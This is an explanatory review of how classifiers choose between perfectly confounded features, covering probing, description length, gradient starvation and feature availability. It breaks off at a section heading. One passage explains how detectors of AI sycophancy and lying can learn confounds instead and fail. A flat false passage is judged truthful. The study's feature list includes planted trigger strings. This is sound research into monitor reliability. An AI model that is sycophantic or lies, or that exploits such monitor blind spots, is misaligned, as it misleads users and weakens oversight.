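# Predicting which of two confounded features a classifier will follow, and how decisively

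## The question and how it is tested

A text classifier is a program that sorts passages into classes after training on labelled examples. Two features of those examples are confounded when they always occur together, so that either one predicts every label. In a simple case from a 2026 study of "feature strength", the author fine-tuned a language model (trained it further, changing its weights) on two classes of passages. Every passage in one class was in Spanish and contained computer code, and every passage in the other was English prose. A model can fit these labels by recognising either Spanish or code, and nothing in the training data favours one over the other. The author then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code. It sorted them by language, putting Spanish prose in the class with Spanish code and English code in the class with English prose.

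Someone who wanted a code detector would have got a language detector instead. The question is whether they could have predicted before training, from properties of the two features, which one the classifier would follow and how decisively.

The underlying problem is usually called spurious correlation. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* defines spurious features as patterns that correlate with the target in the training data but have no inherent relevance to the task, such as the background of a photograph when the task is to classify the object in front. For text, Wang and Culotta's *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* gives the example of the word "Spielberg", which correlates with favourable film reviews but expresses no praise. Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, study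 classifiers that distinguish translated from original text. Some of these classifiers use the topic of a passage instead of any trace of translation.

Correlations of this kind are usually imperfect. Some bad reviews mention Spielberg too, and a model can learn from these exceptions. When two features are perfectly confounded, there are no exceptions, and it isn't obvious which feature is spurious. The labels in the example fit Spanish as well as they fit code, and one is the wrong answer only because whoever collected the data intended the other.

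### The two-by-two grid

Two features with two values each give four combinations, which fit in a grid. In the example, two cells of the grid supply the training data and two stay empty until the test:

| | Contains code | Prose only |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | training, label X | held out |
| **English** | held out | training, label Y |

The two features predict opposite labels only in the two held-out cells. A classifier that follows language should label Spanish prose X and English code Y. One that follows whether the text is code should give the opposite labels.

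There are two ways to confound the same two features. Training on Spanish code against English prose uses the diagonal of the grid. Training on English code against Spanish prose uses the antidiagonal and holds out Spanish code and English prose. If a classifier's choice depended only on some fixed quality of each feature, the same feature would win in both orientations, so a careful test runs both.

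### Commitment, margin and cell gap

A classifier of this kind outputs a probability *p* for each label. Converting *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), measured in nats, is the natural way to compare strong preferences. Even odds are 0 nats, a probability of 90% is about 2.2 nats, 99% is about 4.6, and 99.99% is about 9.2. The conversion matters because many classifiers in the 2026 study end up with probabilities near 0 or 1, where a clear preference and an overwhelming one look almost the same on the probability scale.

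A classifier's *commitment* to a feature in a held-out cell is its log-odds for the label that feature implies. The two features imply opposite labels there, so a commitment of 3 nats to language is also a commitment of −3 nats to code.

Suppose that the classifier assigns label X to Spanish prose with 99% probability and label Y to English code with 90% probability. Both answers follow language, with commitments of 4.6 and 2.2 nats. The *margin* of language over code is the average of the two commitments, 3.4 nats, and language is the winner because the margin is positive. The *cell gap* is the difference between the two commitments, 2.4 nats.

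The 2026 study, which calls the margin the feature difference, averages log-odds rather than probabilities. Averaging the probabilities in the example would give 94.5%, or about 2.8 nats, because probabilities cannot exceed 100% and the very high commitment in one cell would therefore count for less. Using both cells also removes the effect of any general lean towards answering X, whatever the passage. Such a lean raises the commitment to language in the Spanish prose cell and lowers it by the same amount in the English code cell, so it cancels out in the margin, though not in the cell gap.

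There are thus three things to predict, and they are not equally hard. Predicting the winner is a yes-or-no question, so a random guess is right half the time. Predicting the margin requires a number for each pair of features. The cell gap must be predicted separately, because a given margin is compatible with almost any gap. For example, if the commitments to language are 7.4 nats for Spanish prose and −0.6 for English code, the margin is 3.4 nats, as before, and language still wins. But the gap is now 8 nats, and in the English code cell the classifier gives the label that language implies only about 35% of the time. A correct prediction of the margin would mislead a user whose inputs were mostly English code. The 2026 study failed to predict which cell shows the stronger commitment to the winning feature.

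### Why ordinary test accuracy does not help

The standard way to check a classifier is to set aside some of the collected data before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. Here that check can't show which feature the classifier learned, because the data set aside come from the same two cells as the training data. A classifier that has learned language and one that has learned code both score 100%, however many test passages are collected from the same source.

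Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define this point formally. They define a shortcut as a feature that a network learns easily but that is wrong for the task. To measure reliance on it, they use pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and agree in the other. For pairs that differ only in feature A, S(A) is how often the classifier gives both inputs the same label minus how often their true labels agree. S(B) is the same quantity for pairs that differ only in feature B. Feature A is a shortcut relative to B if S(A) is smaller than S(B), and the size of the shortcut bias is (S(B) − S(A)) / 2.

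When code is the true criterion, the classifier that follows language has a shortcut bias of 1, the largest possible value. Two passages that differ only in language have the same true label, but the classifier always labels them differently, so S(language) is 0 − 1 = −1. Two passages that differ only in code have different true labels, but the classifier always gives them the same one, so S(code) is 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is undefined on ordinary test data, which contains only Spanish code and English prose, because no two passages differ in just one feature.

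Li and colleagues propose a measure that requires a true label and uses only the classifier's final label, so it treats a 51% preference the same as a 99.99% one. The margin requires no true label and keeps the size of the preference. It is better suited to perfect confounding, where the training data do not determine which feature is correct.

Both measures require test inputs on which the features disagree. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* uses such inputs for a different purpose. It retrains only the last layer of a network, on held-out data in which the spurious correlation no longer holds, to measure how much information about the intended feature can be decoded from the network's internal representation. Commitment instead concerns the network's answers, and a network may contain that information without using it to answer.

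Confounded features are a practical problem for people who build detectors of bad behaviour in AI systems. Suppose a developer wants to detect sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user against the facts, but the user is visibly looking for validation in every example the developer can collect. The classifier may learn to recognise validation-seeking users. It will then miss sycophancy towards everybody else, even though its accuracy on the collected data looks excellent. A similar problem can arise with lying. In the 2026 study, a classifier had to separate emotional lies from truthful passages in a flat tone. When tested on a flat passage in which every sentence was false (for example, that ocean tides come from clockwork engines under the Atlantic), it classified the passage as truthful at 5.6 nats, a probability of more than 99%. This is a single passage, but lying and sycophancy both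 rank among the weakest features in the study.

### The design of the 2026 study

The feature-strength study is an informal research post without peer review, and it is also the most direct attempt so far to answer the question. Its author compiled 37 binary text features, which range from the trivial to the kind of thing that a safety monitor would look for. Language models sorted them into five groups:

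| Group | Number of features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Surface and mechanical | 4 | code or no code; many exact figures or none |
| Style and voice | 11 | Spanish or English; confident or hedged; emotional or neutral |
| Discourse and structure | 6 | questions or statements; a story or an explanation |
| Content and behaviour | 7 | false or accurate claims; harmful or benign advice; refusing or complying |
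| Triggers | 9 | one planted random string; text in capitals; letters swapped for digits |

Thirty-seven features make 666 pairs. The author could build all four cells of the grid for 663 of these, and trained each pair in both orientations, for a total of 1,326 contests. All the main experiments use Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model with 1.7 billion parameters, without any chat formatting. The author repeated parts of the work on other models, some of them much larger.

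The passages for both classes started from the same pool of short topics, such as how diet influences mood, so that the topic would carry no information about the label. Some features needed special topics. The topics for code against prose all concern programming, and each topic for the medical feature has a clinical and an everyday version, for example reopening a blocked artery and reopening a clogged drain. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the company Anthropic, then wrote a passage on each topic with both required feature values. A short program applied the mechanical features, such as planted strings. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model from the same company, read every passage and judged the two features separately, using each one's definition, to confirm that the passage belonged in its cell.

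The author also matched passage length in the held-out cells but not in the training cells, so a classifier could still learn during training that, say, longer passages belong to class X. But if passages in the two held-out cells have the same length, this cue pushes both towards the same label, and its effect largely cancels in the margin. As a check, the author tried to predict the winners from such incidental properties alone. Length was right 53% of the time, and topic and paragraph layout were right 50% of the time, which is chance level. Vocabulary did better, at about 67%. The author attributes this to pairs like Spanish and English, whose words differ anyway. That explanation is plausible because vocabulary is a large part of what defines some features.

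Each contest involves three classifiers, and much of what follows depends on the differences between them.

For the *full fine-tune*, the model reads a prompt that contains the passage, a statement that it belongs to category X or Y, and a request for a single-letter answer. Training adjusts all the model's weights, but the training signal comes only from the letter it answers with.

The other two are linear probes. When a language model reads a text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for each token (a word or a piece of a word). A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a label from a weighted sum of these numbers. Training sets the weights and doesn't change the model. The *passage-averaged probe* uses activations averaged over all the tokens of the passage, which the model reads without a question. The *decision-token probe* uses activations from only the last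 token of the full prompt, where the model is about to answer. A mark that occurs once in a long passage contributes little to the average, but it may still strongly affect the activations at the decision token.

The author used the margins to compute one strength score per feature, separately for each kind of classifier, and then used the scores to predict which feature would win in pairs left out of the calculation. More than 90% of these predictions were correct for the passage-averaged probe and for the fine-tuned model.

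### How reliable the study is

The author designed the experiments and wrote the text. An automated research scaffold developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran part of the work, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, did much of the rest. The author reports that both tools often misinterpreted their instructions, and rates the project's rigour as slightly below that of a mid-programme update at MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers.

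Nobody reviewed the code in detail. Checking mostly meant reading the write-ups to see whether the design and baselines made sense, running an automated reviewer, and confirming on a sample that the released code reproduced the headline numbers. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. With so many experiments, at least one is likely to be faulty even if the main pattern holds, so a finding that appears in several places deserves more trust than one that rests on a single experiment. Some of the supporting checks cover only an earlier list of 21 features, from before the author added many of the triggers and safety-related features.

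The author worries most, with good reason, about the generation of the passages, which was only spot-checked. If Claude Haiku tends to write false passages in a certain tone, for instance, that tone becomes a third feature that accompanies lying in every pair that includes lying. A checker that judges only the two intended features would not detect it. Agreement among the three classifiers would not reveal the problem either, because they all learn from the same passages.

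## Predicting from how easily each feature can be extracted

An obvious guess is that a classifier follows whichever of two confounded features is easier to learn. Using this guess to make predictions requires measuring ease before training, which researchers usually do from a network's activations, also called its representation of the input. A feature's *extractability* is how little data and effort a classifier needs to learn the feature from that representation. Several theories explain why a classifier should follow the easier feature, but we can test whether it does without knowing which theory is right.

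### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran an early test of the guess on image classifiers. They generated 100,000 pictures of single objects, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. This let them select training sets in which two features were perfectly redundant (for example, every triangle was red and every trapezoid was orange) while the third varied freely.

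They used two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Before training, they recorded the activations in the upper layers and trained linear probes to read off each feature. Layers with random weights still preserve much of the information in a picture, and the probes beat chance (14.3% for seven classes) on all three features. Colour was easiest, with perfect accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50, followed by shape and then texture. On a separate set of pictures of large letters made up of small ones, probes on the untrained AlexNet identified each letter more than 60% of the time, against a chance level of 4.3%.

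Hermann and Lampinen then trained the networks on pairs of redundant features and probed them again, using pictures in which the features were independent. After AlexNet was trained on redundant colour and shape, colour could be decoded from its activations almost perfectly, and shape much less accurately. In two of the three layers, shape was harder to decode than before training. When shape and texture were redundant, shape was easier to decode than texture. ResNet-50 showed the same order, so in both networks the ranking after training matched the ranking in the untrained network.

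That forecast was successful, but it covered only two redundant pairs, and random guessing would get both right one time in four. It also predicted what a probe could decode from the trained network, not the network's commitment in a held-out cell.

A second experiment did measure behaviour, using strings of 32 zeros and ones as inputs. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature, while the hard one required comparing two digits (it was present if exactly one of them was 1). Hermann and Lampinen kept the hard feature's *predictivity*, how often it matched the label, at 90% and varied the easy feature's. They measured reliance on each feature with test data in which the other was useless. Even when the easy feature's predictivity was only 80%, the network relied on it more than on the hard one. In an untrained network, a probe could read the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and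 the hard feature no better than chance.

When the easy feature's predictivity was 65%, though, the network learned it first, then shifted towards the hard feature as training went on. Being easier to extract can therefore make up for only some loss of predictivity.

### Measuring extractability in bits

Probe accuracy is a crude measure of ease, because probes for two features can both reach nearly 100% even when one needs far more training data than the other. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, for example, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes on the lowest layer of ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. They also trained probes on a control task, in which every word had a randomly chosen tag that the probe had to memorise. Accuracy was 93.7% on the real task and 96.3% on the control, so by accuracy alone the representation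 would seem to contain the random tags better than the parts of speech.

Their alternative is *minimum description length* (MDL). Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the representations of 1,000 passages, but only the sender knows which passages contain the feature. The sender wants to transmit these 1,000 yes-or-no labels in as few bits as possible. The version called online coding works as follows.

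1. The sender transmits a first block of labels uncompressed, at one bit each.
2. Both sides train identical classifiers on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the classifier to compress the next block. A label to which the classifier gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. That is 1 bit at 50%, about 0.015 bits at 99%, and 6.6 bits at 1%, so confident mistakes are expensive.
4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until no labels remain.

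With *K* possible labels and a first block of *t*₁ examples, the total is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(correct label),

where the sum runs over every label after the first block, and each *p* comes from a classifier trained only on earlier blocks. Nobody has to transmit anything in practice. The researcher trains a classifier on larger and larger portions of the data and adds up its losses on the portion that comes next.

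In this invented example, both features would reach 99% accuracy with all 1,000 labels:

| Labels sent | Easy feature: probability of correct label | Bits | Hard feature: probability of correct label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no classifier yet | 100 | no classifier yet | 100 |
| 101–200 | 99% | 1 | 50% | 100 |
| 201–400 | 99% | 3 | 60% | 147 |
| 401–1,000 | 99% | 9 | 90% | 91 |
| **Total** | | **113** | | **439** (rounded) |

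The hard feature's total is almost four times as large because the classifier needs more examples before it can predict anything. A low total means high extractability. In the ELMo case, Voita and Titov found that the real tags took 173 kilobits and the random ones 302, which reverses the misleading ranking by accuracy.

### Target features and spurious cues

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used description length to predict which feature a language model would adopt. They started from a puzzle about the 2018 language model BERT. After fine-tuning to decide whether one sentence implies another, BERT predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the words are the same. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy. Word overlap also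 wasn't a fully reliable cue, since 10% of the training examples with this kind of overlap had a different label.

Lovering and colleagues call a feature the *target* if it determines the label by definition, and *spurious* if it only tends to accompany the target in training. An example can have both features, neither, only the target or only the spurious one. When the training data contains only "both" and "neither" examples, the two features are perfectly confounded. They then replaced part of this data with spurious-only examples, whose negative label is evidence that the spurious feature doesn't determine the label.

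The *spurious-only rate* is the share of spurious-only examples in the training set. The *spurious-only error* is how often the trained classifier mislabels new spurious-only examples. When the rate is zero, these examples are a held-out cell, and an error near 100% means that the classifier follows the spurious feature on them. The paper's predictor is the *relative extractability* of the target, MDL(spurious) / MDL(target). A value above 1 means that the target is easier to extract than the spurious feature.

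These code lengths come from training the whole classifier rather than a probe on fixed activations. They are therefore closer to a measure of how quickly fine-tuning learns each feature alone than of how easily a probe could extract the feature from the activations before fine-tuning. This makes them a more natural predictor for fine-tuned models, but it also makes the prediction a little less surprising, because the predictor and the outcome come from the same kind of training.

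### Number sequences

The first test used sequences of ten numbers and a small recurrent network. The spurious cue was always the presence of the number 2. There were four targets, and the code lengths, in kilobits, show how unequal the contests were:

| Target | MDL of cue | MDL of target | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| The sequence begins with a duplicate | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
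| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first number equals the last | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

With the easy target, a spurious-only rate of 0.001 (about 200 examples in a training set of 200,000) was enough for zero error. With the hardest target, the network kept making errors even when spurious-only examples made up a large part of the training data. It could learn to classify sequences with both features correctly, but it did not learn to recognise the target without the cue.

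The result is clear but covers only the extremes, since one target is slightly easier to extract than the cue and the other three are hundreds of times harder. Two of the targets have code lengths above 200 kilobits, which is what it takes to send the 200,000 yes-or-no labels uncompressed. Lovering and colleagues explain that classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted and made confident mistakes on later ones. These targets were certainly hard, but their exact code lengths partly reflect how badly a classifier fails with little data.

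### Twenty pairs in English sentences

In the second, more informative test, Lovering and colleagues generated English sentences from templates and fine-tuned five models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The targets came from three rules of grammar: subject-verb agreement, where words such as "ever" can appear, and when a verb can lack its object. The cues were simpler properties, such as sentence length, tense or the presence of particular words. For example, "No student who was wrong ever resigned" and "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" both contain a negation, but only the first is grammatical.

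The templates gave 20 datasets, with 2,000 training examples each before the addition of spurious-only ones. For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues found the lowest of seven spurious-only rates, from 0 to 50%, at which a model's test score exceeded 0.99. They took this rate as the evidence the model needed to adopt the target. They then computed rank correlations, which compare the ordering of the datasets by extractability with their ordering by evidence needed. A correlation of −1 would mean that the orders are exactly opposite:

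| Model | MDL of target alone | MDL of cue alone | Ratio of the two | Difference of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 | −0.84 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.73 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 | −0.74 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.52 |
| Recurrent network with GloVe word vectors | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

As expected, the signs in the ratio column show that the easier the target is to extract relative to the cue, the less evidence the model needs. When the target was easier than the cue, the pretrained models often adopted it without any spurious-only examples. This finding applies most directly to perfect confounding.

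Relative extractability should predict which feature a classifier follows better than either feature's own extractability, because the same target can be easier to extract than one competing cue and harder than another. In the basic version of the sentences with missing objects, the cue based on singular and plural nouns has a code 15 to 165 times as long as the cue based on sentence length, depending on the model. The target's own code length changes by less than a factor of two between the same datasets, so a score for the target alone can't reflect how much the cue's extractability changes.

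The table supports this argument less evenly than the headline correlations suggest. For T5, the ratio predicts much better than either feature's code length alone. For RoBERTa, it is practically no better than the cue's code length (−0.74 against −0.73), and for GPT-2 the gain is also small. The choice of datasets probably explains much of this. Within each model, the targets' code lengths differ by less than a factor of ten, while the cues' differ by factors of 15 to nearly 300. When the targets vary so much less than the cues, the cue's code length will predict most of the outcome. A fairer test of relative extractability would include targets whose code lengths vary as widely as the cues'.

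The strength of the relation also depends on how one measures it. As a check, Lovering and colleagues replaced description length with the area under the validation loss curve, a closely related measure of how fast a classifier learns. T5's correlation for the ratio strengthened to −0.81, BERT's weakened to −0.64, and the GloVe network's fell to almost zero, at 0.02. On a web page about the work, they correlate relative extractability with the average test score instead of the evidence needed. These correlations are positive because a higher score is better. They are 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2, 0.57 for T5 and 0.14 for the GloVe network. For the four pretrained models, the relation has the same direction under each measure, but the models' ranking changes. The GloVe network is a poor test case because it could learn only 11 of the 20 targets even in isolation.

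### From evidence needed to the margin

With only 20 datasets, the correlations are imprecise. For T5's correlation of −0.67, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to −0.85. Even this interval is too narrow, because the approximation assumes the datasets are independent, but they share three grammatical rules and a handful of cues.

A correlation also doesn't show that extractability causes the choice. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this and, to help test for causation, suggest training a model on an intermediate task that makes one feature easier to extract, then checking whether its later choice changes.

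The target's code length was also hard to measure directly in the English sentences, because this requires comparing target-only sentences with sentences that have neither feature, and target-only sentences were often difficult to generate. Lovering and colleagues instead trained classifiers to separate "both" from "spurious only", so that the cue was always present and only the target varied. They checked this indirect method on the number sequences, where both methods were possible. The four targets stayed in the same order, but the hardest one's code length was 398 kilobits by the indirect method and 607 by the direct one. The indirect scores are therefore good enough for ranking targets, but less trustworthy as measurements of code length.

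The lack of target-only sentences also means that the English tests cover only one of the two held-out cells, and computing a margin or a cell gap requires both.

Even in the cell that Lovering and colleagues tested, the evidence a model needs is a different quantity from its commitment. A model that needs no spurious-only examples follows the target under perfect confounding. In every other case, whether the model needed a rate of 0.1% or 50%, the confounded data alone were not enough. The rate plausibly rises with the strength of the model's original preference for the cue, but nobody can convert it into nats without measuring both.

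*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) uses additional evidence in a similar way. It first checks that RoBERTa models can learn each feature, then fine-tunes them on data that support a linguistic rule and a surface cue equally well. If two models both follow the surface cue, the one that needs fewer clarifying examples to switch to the linguistic rule leans more strongly towards it. Like the margin, the number of examples needed distinguishes between models that follow the same feature. But measuring it requires changing the training data, while the margin describes the classifier trained on the original data.

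Every code length in the English experiments requires spurious-only examples, but a developer who can collect these before training could add them to the training set to weaken the confounding directly. A forecast from extractability is therefore most useful when the developer can vary each feature in other data that is easier to obtain, such as generated text, and expects the ranking to carry over.

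### What later work kept and changed

Researchers have continued to measure how much effort a feature takes to learn. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) argues that they should measure how much a representation improves a learner's inductive bias for a task (its preference for some rules over others), rather than how much linguistic structure the representation contains. Lovering and colleagues interpret their own results similarly. In the probing paper's 28 tasks, random representations never gave a better bias than pretrained ones, although the simpler fastText word vectors may suit some grammatical tasks better than BERT.

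Researchers have also used description length to diagnose trained models. *ALVIN* (2024), a paper on choosing which examples to label, applies it to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. It finds that earlier selection methods made two known shortcuts, word overlap and negation, easier to extract. *MultiContrievers* (2024) applies the measure to text retrieval and cites a 2022 finding that the extractability of gender in language models predicts gender bias in two other tasks. These results support a link between extractability and use, but a measurement on a trained model can't forecast what training will do. It also doesn't establish on its own that the model uses the feature, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out.

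Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) made the most important revision in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They removed the competition between features by training small networks to predict an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in their activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later account of this work, puts the shares at over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one.

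Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed it, though the easy feature still dominated. The rest seems to arise because a network can encode a complicated feature in more ways, which spreads the feature's share over more dimensions.

Lampinen and colleagues then trained new classifiers on these activations, with labels that both features predicted equally well. When the features were only weakly predictive, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As predictivity rose, the classifiers increasingly favoured the easy feature. Predictivity is at its maximum when the features are perfectly confounded. Probe accuracy would have suggested equal reliance, since both features could be decoded from the activations. The classifiers' preference therefore seems to depend on how strongly the representation encodes each feature, not merely on whether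 it does.

The same paper also shows that features that are easier or learned earlier are not always encoded more strongly. When image networks learned to report colour, texture and shape through separate outputs, ordinary convolutional networks encoded colour most strongly, as expected. ResNets encoded shape most strongly, even though they too learned colour first and shape last. The pattern changed again when the pictures contained three objects. In simpler networks, a common combination of training settings (the Adam optimiser with moderate dropout) led to the hard feature being encoded slightly more strongly by the end of training. These findings are about activations, not choices between confounded features.

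Most of this evidence comes from small networks or from language models that are now several generations old. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) uses more recent language models to study the related problem of predicting, before fine-tuning, how performance will change in other domains. Its method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method could predict which of these features fine-tuning would shift. Predictions from the raw activations overlapped little with the actual shifts, and neither the size of the raw activations nor the similarity between the training and test domains correlated strongly with the changes in performance. The experiments did not test confounded features against each other, so they don't contradict the earlier results, but they suggest that forecasts for a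 modern model can depend heavily on how its activations are represented.

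## Why training favours the more available feature

The experiments with probes and code lengths suggest that classifiers tend to follow the easier of two confounded features, but do not explain why a classifier that could use both would largely neglect one. Most explanations start from gradient descent, the standard method for training networks. Each step changes every weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the outputs fit the labels. The changes shrink as the fit improves.

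### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for one consequence of this shrinking. A network learns the most frequent features of a class first, which leaves too little gradient to learn the rarer ones properly. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to features that differ in strength. Once a network classifies an example confidently using one feature, the example contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so the network learns little more about the example's other features.

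Logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs log-odds, is simple enough to follow by hand. Take the earlier example of Spanish code (label X) against English prose (label Y). Language enters as +2 for Spanish and −2 for English, and code as +1 for code and −1 for prose, so language is the larger feature. Both weights start at zero. The log-odds of the correct label on any training passage are

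*m* = 2*w*(language) + *w*(code),

and the loss is ln(1 + e^−*m*). With a learning rate of 1, each step adds 2*p* to the language weight and *p* to the code weight, where *p* = 1 / (1 + e^*m*) is the probability that the classifier still gives to the wrong label. Language's contribution to *m* is twice its weight, so it grows by 4*p* per step, while code's grows by *p*.

| Step | *p* before the step | Contribution of language | Contribution of code | Contribution of code if trained alone |
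|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 2.30 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.053 | 2.52 | 0.63 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 2.68 | 0.67 | 1.41 |

After one step, *p* has fallen from 50% to under 8%, mostly because of language, and code's later gains are tiny. After a thousand steps, code contributes about 1.7 nats, compared with about 6.9 if it had been the only feature. In Spanish prose, the two features push in opposite directions, so the commitment to language is the difference between their contributions, which is 2.0 nats after four steps and about 5.1 after a thousand.

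The contributions of language and code stay in the ratio 4:1 throughout training, although language is only twice as large as code. This is because a larger input makes its weight grow faster and is then multiplied by that weight. For features of sizes *a* and *b*, the ratio is *a*² : *b*². The shrinking gradient prevents code from reaching the level it would have reached alone, but it doesn't create the imbalance.

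Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation for networks whose output is approximately linear in their weights. They decompose the training data into perpendicular directions, each with a strength *s*. Direction *i* starves direction *j* if increasing *s*ᵢ² reduces the trained network's response to *j*. They prove this happens for two directions of unequal strength when their examples overlap slightly and training penalises large weights.

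These directions may not match features a person would name. In the worked example, all passages lie on one line, so the decomposition finds a single direction that mixes language and code. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover two perfectly confounded features of fixed size, although the gradient shrinks in that case too.

Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a small nonlinear network on points in a plane. When a straight line could only just separate the classes, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. When they shifted the points slightly so that no straight line could separate the classes, it used both. Longer training and several standard forms of regularisation didn't make it use the vertical coordinate in the separable case.

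Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, penalises large outputs instead of large weights, so that the network can't become very confident from one feature. They tested it by training networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. The digits were coloured, and colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The penalised network still learned colour, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh them. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the test conditions to tune the settings.

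Spectral decoupling helps less when the features are perfectly confounded. In the worked example, the penalty would shrink both contributions but leave their ratio at 4:1, so the classifier would still follow language, though less decisively.

Gradient starvation explains why learning slows after a network finds one adequate feature. *Simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions first, concerns which feature the network finds. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this bias with a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network could fit the book by learning chess or by following the arrows, and it would typically learn to follow the arrows. This is perfect confounding, so the book gives the network no incentive to learn chess afterwards.

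### Predictivity and availability

A feature can be strong because it reliably indicates the label or because it is prominent in the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate these causes and point out that the notion of strength in *Gradient Starvation* mixes them. They call the first *predictivity*, and define a feature's *availability* as whatever makes a model more likely to use the feature than its predictivity alone would justify.

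They generated artificial examples with a label *y* of +1 or −1 and two hidden values, *z*ₛ for the potential shortcut and *z*꜀ for the core feature. Each value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on *μ* when the label is +1 and on −*μ* when it is −1. When *μ* is 1.28, for example, the value has the same sign as the label 90% of the time, so its predictivity is 0.9.

They varied availability in two ways. *Amplification* multiplies a feature's hidden value before it enters the input as a vector in a random direction, so more amplification makes the vector longer. *Nesting* passes a feature through several layers of a random nonlinear network, which the classifier must in effect undo to recover the value. The classifier's only input is the sum of the two features' vectors, which has 100 dimensions.

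To measure which feature a trained classifier uses, Hermann and colleagues recorded its decision *ŷ* at 900 points on an even grid of the two hidden values. They define

reliance = (2/*n*) × ( |Σ *ŷ* sign(*z*ₛ)| − |Σ *ŷ* sign(*z*꜀)| ),

where *n* is the number of points. With decisions coded as 0 or 1, reliance is 1 for a classifier that follows only the shortcut, −1 for one that follows only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally.

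Some reliance on the shortcut can be statistically correct, since the shortcut carries information about the label. The *shortcut bias* is therefore the model's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the optimal classifier, which linear discriminant analysis finds for data of this kind. If both features are equally predictive, the optimal classifier uses them equally. Like the measure Li and colleagues propose, the shortcut bias depends only on the model's final decisions.

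The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 in all these experiments:

| What varied | Network | Predictivity of shortcut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | 8 layers, ReLU | 0.9 | The network preferred the more amplified feature |
| Amplification and predictivity | 8 layers, ReLU | below 0.9 | Enough amplification outweighed lower predictivity |
| Depth | several widths and depths, ReLU; shortcut amplified 64 times as much | 0.85 | Bias grew with depth |
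| Activation function | 2 layers; shortcut amplified 32 times as much | 0.9 | ReLU and tanh gave more bias than a linear network |
| Nesting | 8 layers, ReLU; core feature more deeply nested | varied | The network preferred the less nested feature |
| Pixel area | ResNet-18, on images of a circle and a square | 0.9 | Bias grew as the shortcut's object became larger |

ReLU and tanh are functions applied between layers to make a network nonlinear. In the image experiment, each object's colour encoded its hidden value. When the larger object had four times the area of the smaller one, ResNet-18 was biased towards the larger object even when it was less predictive.

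All these networks learned by minimising squared error, so the preference for available features doesn't depend on cross-entropy, the loss that Pezeshki and colleagues analyse.

Hermann and colleagues found similar results with photographs. They trained ResNet-18 to tell waterbirds from land birds when the background usually, but not always, matched the bird. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much faster than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey made the network rely more on the bird. Here, availability depends on properties that can be measured before training, such as the bird's size and the background's colour, but the term covers so many properties that there is not yet a single number for it.

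### The neural tangent kernel

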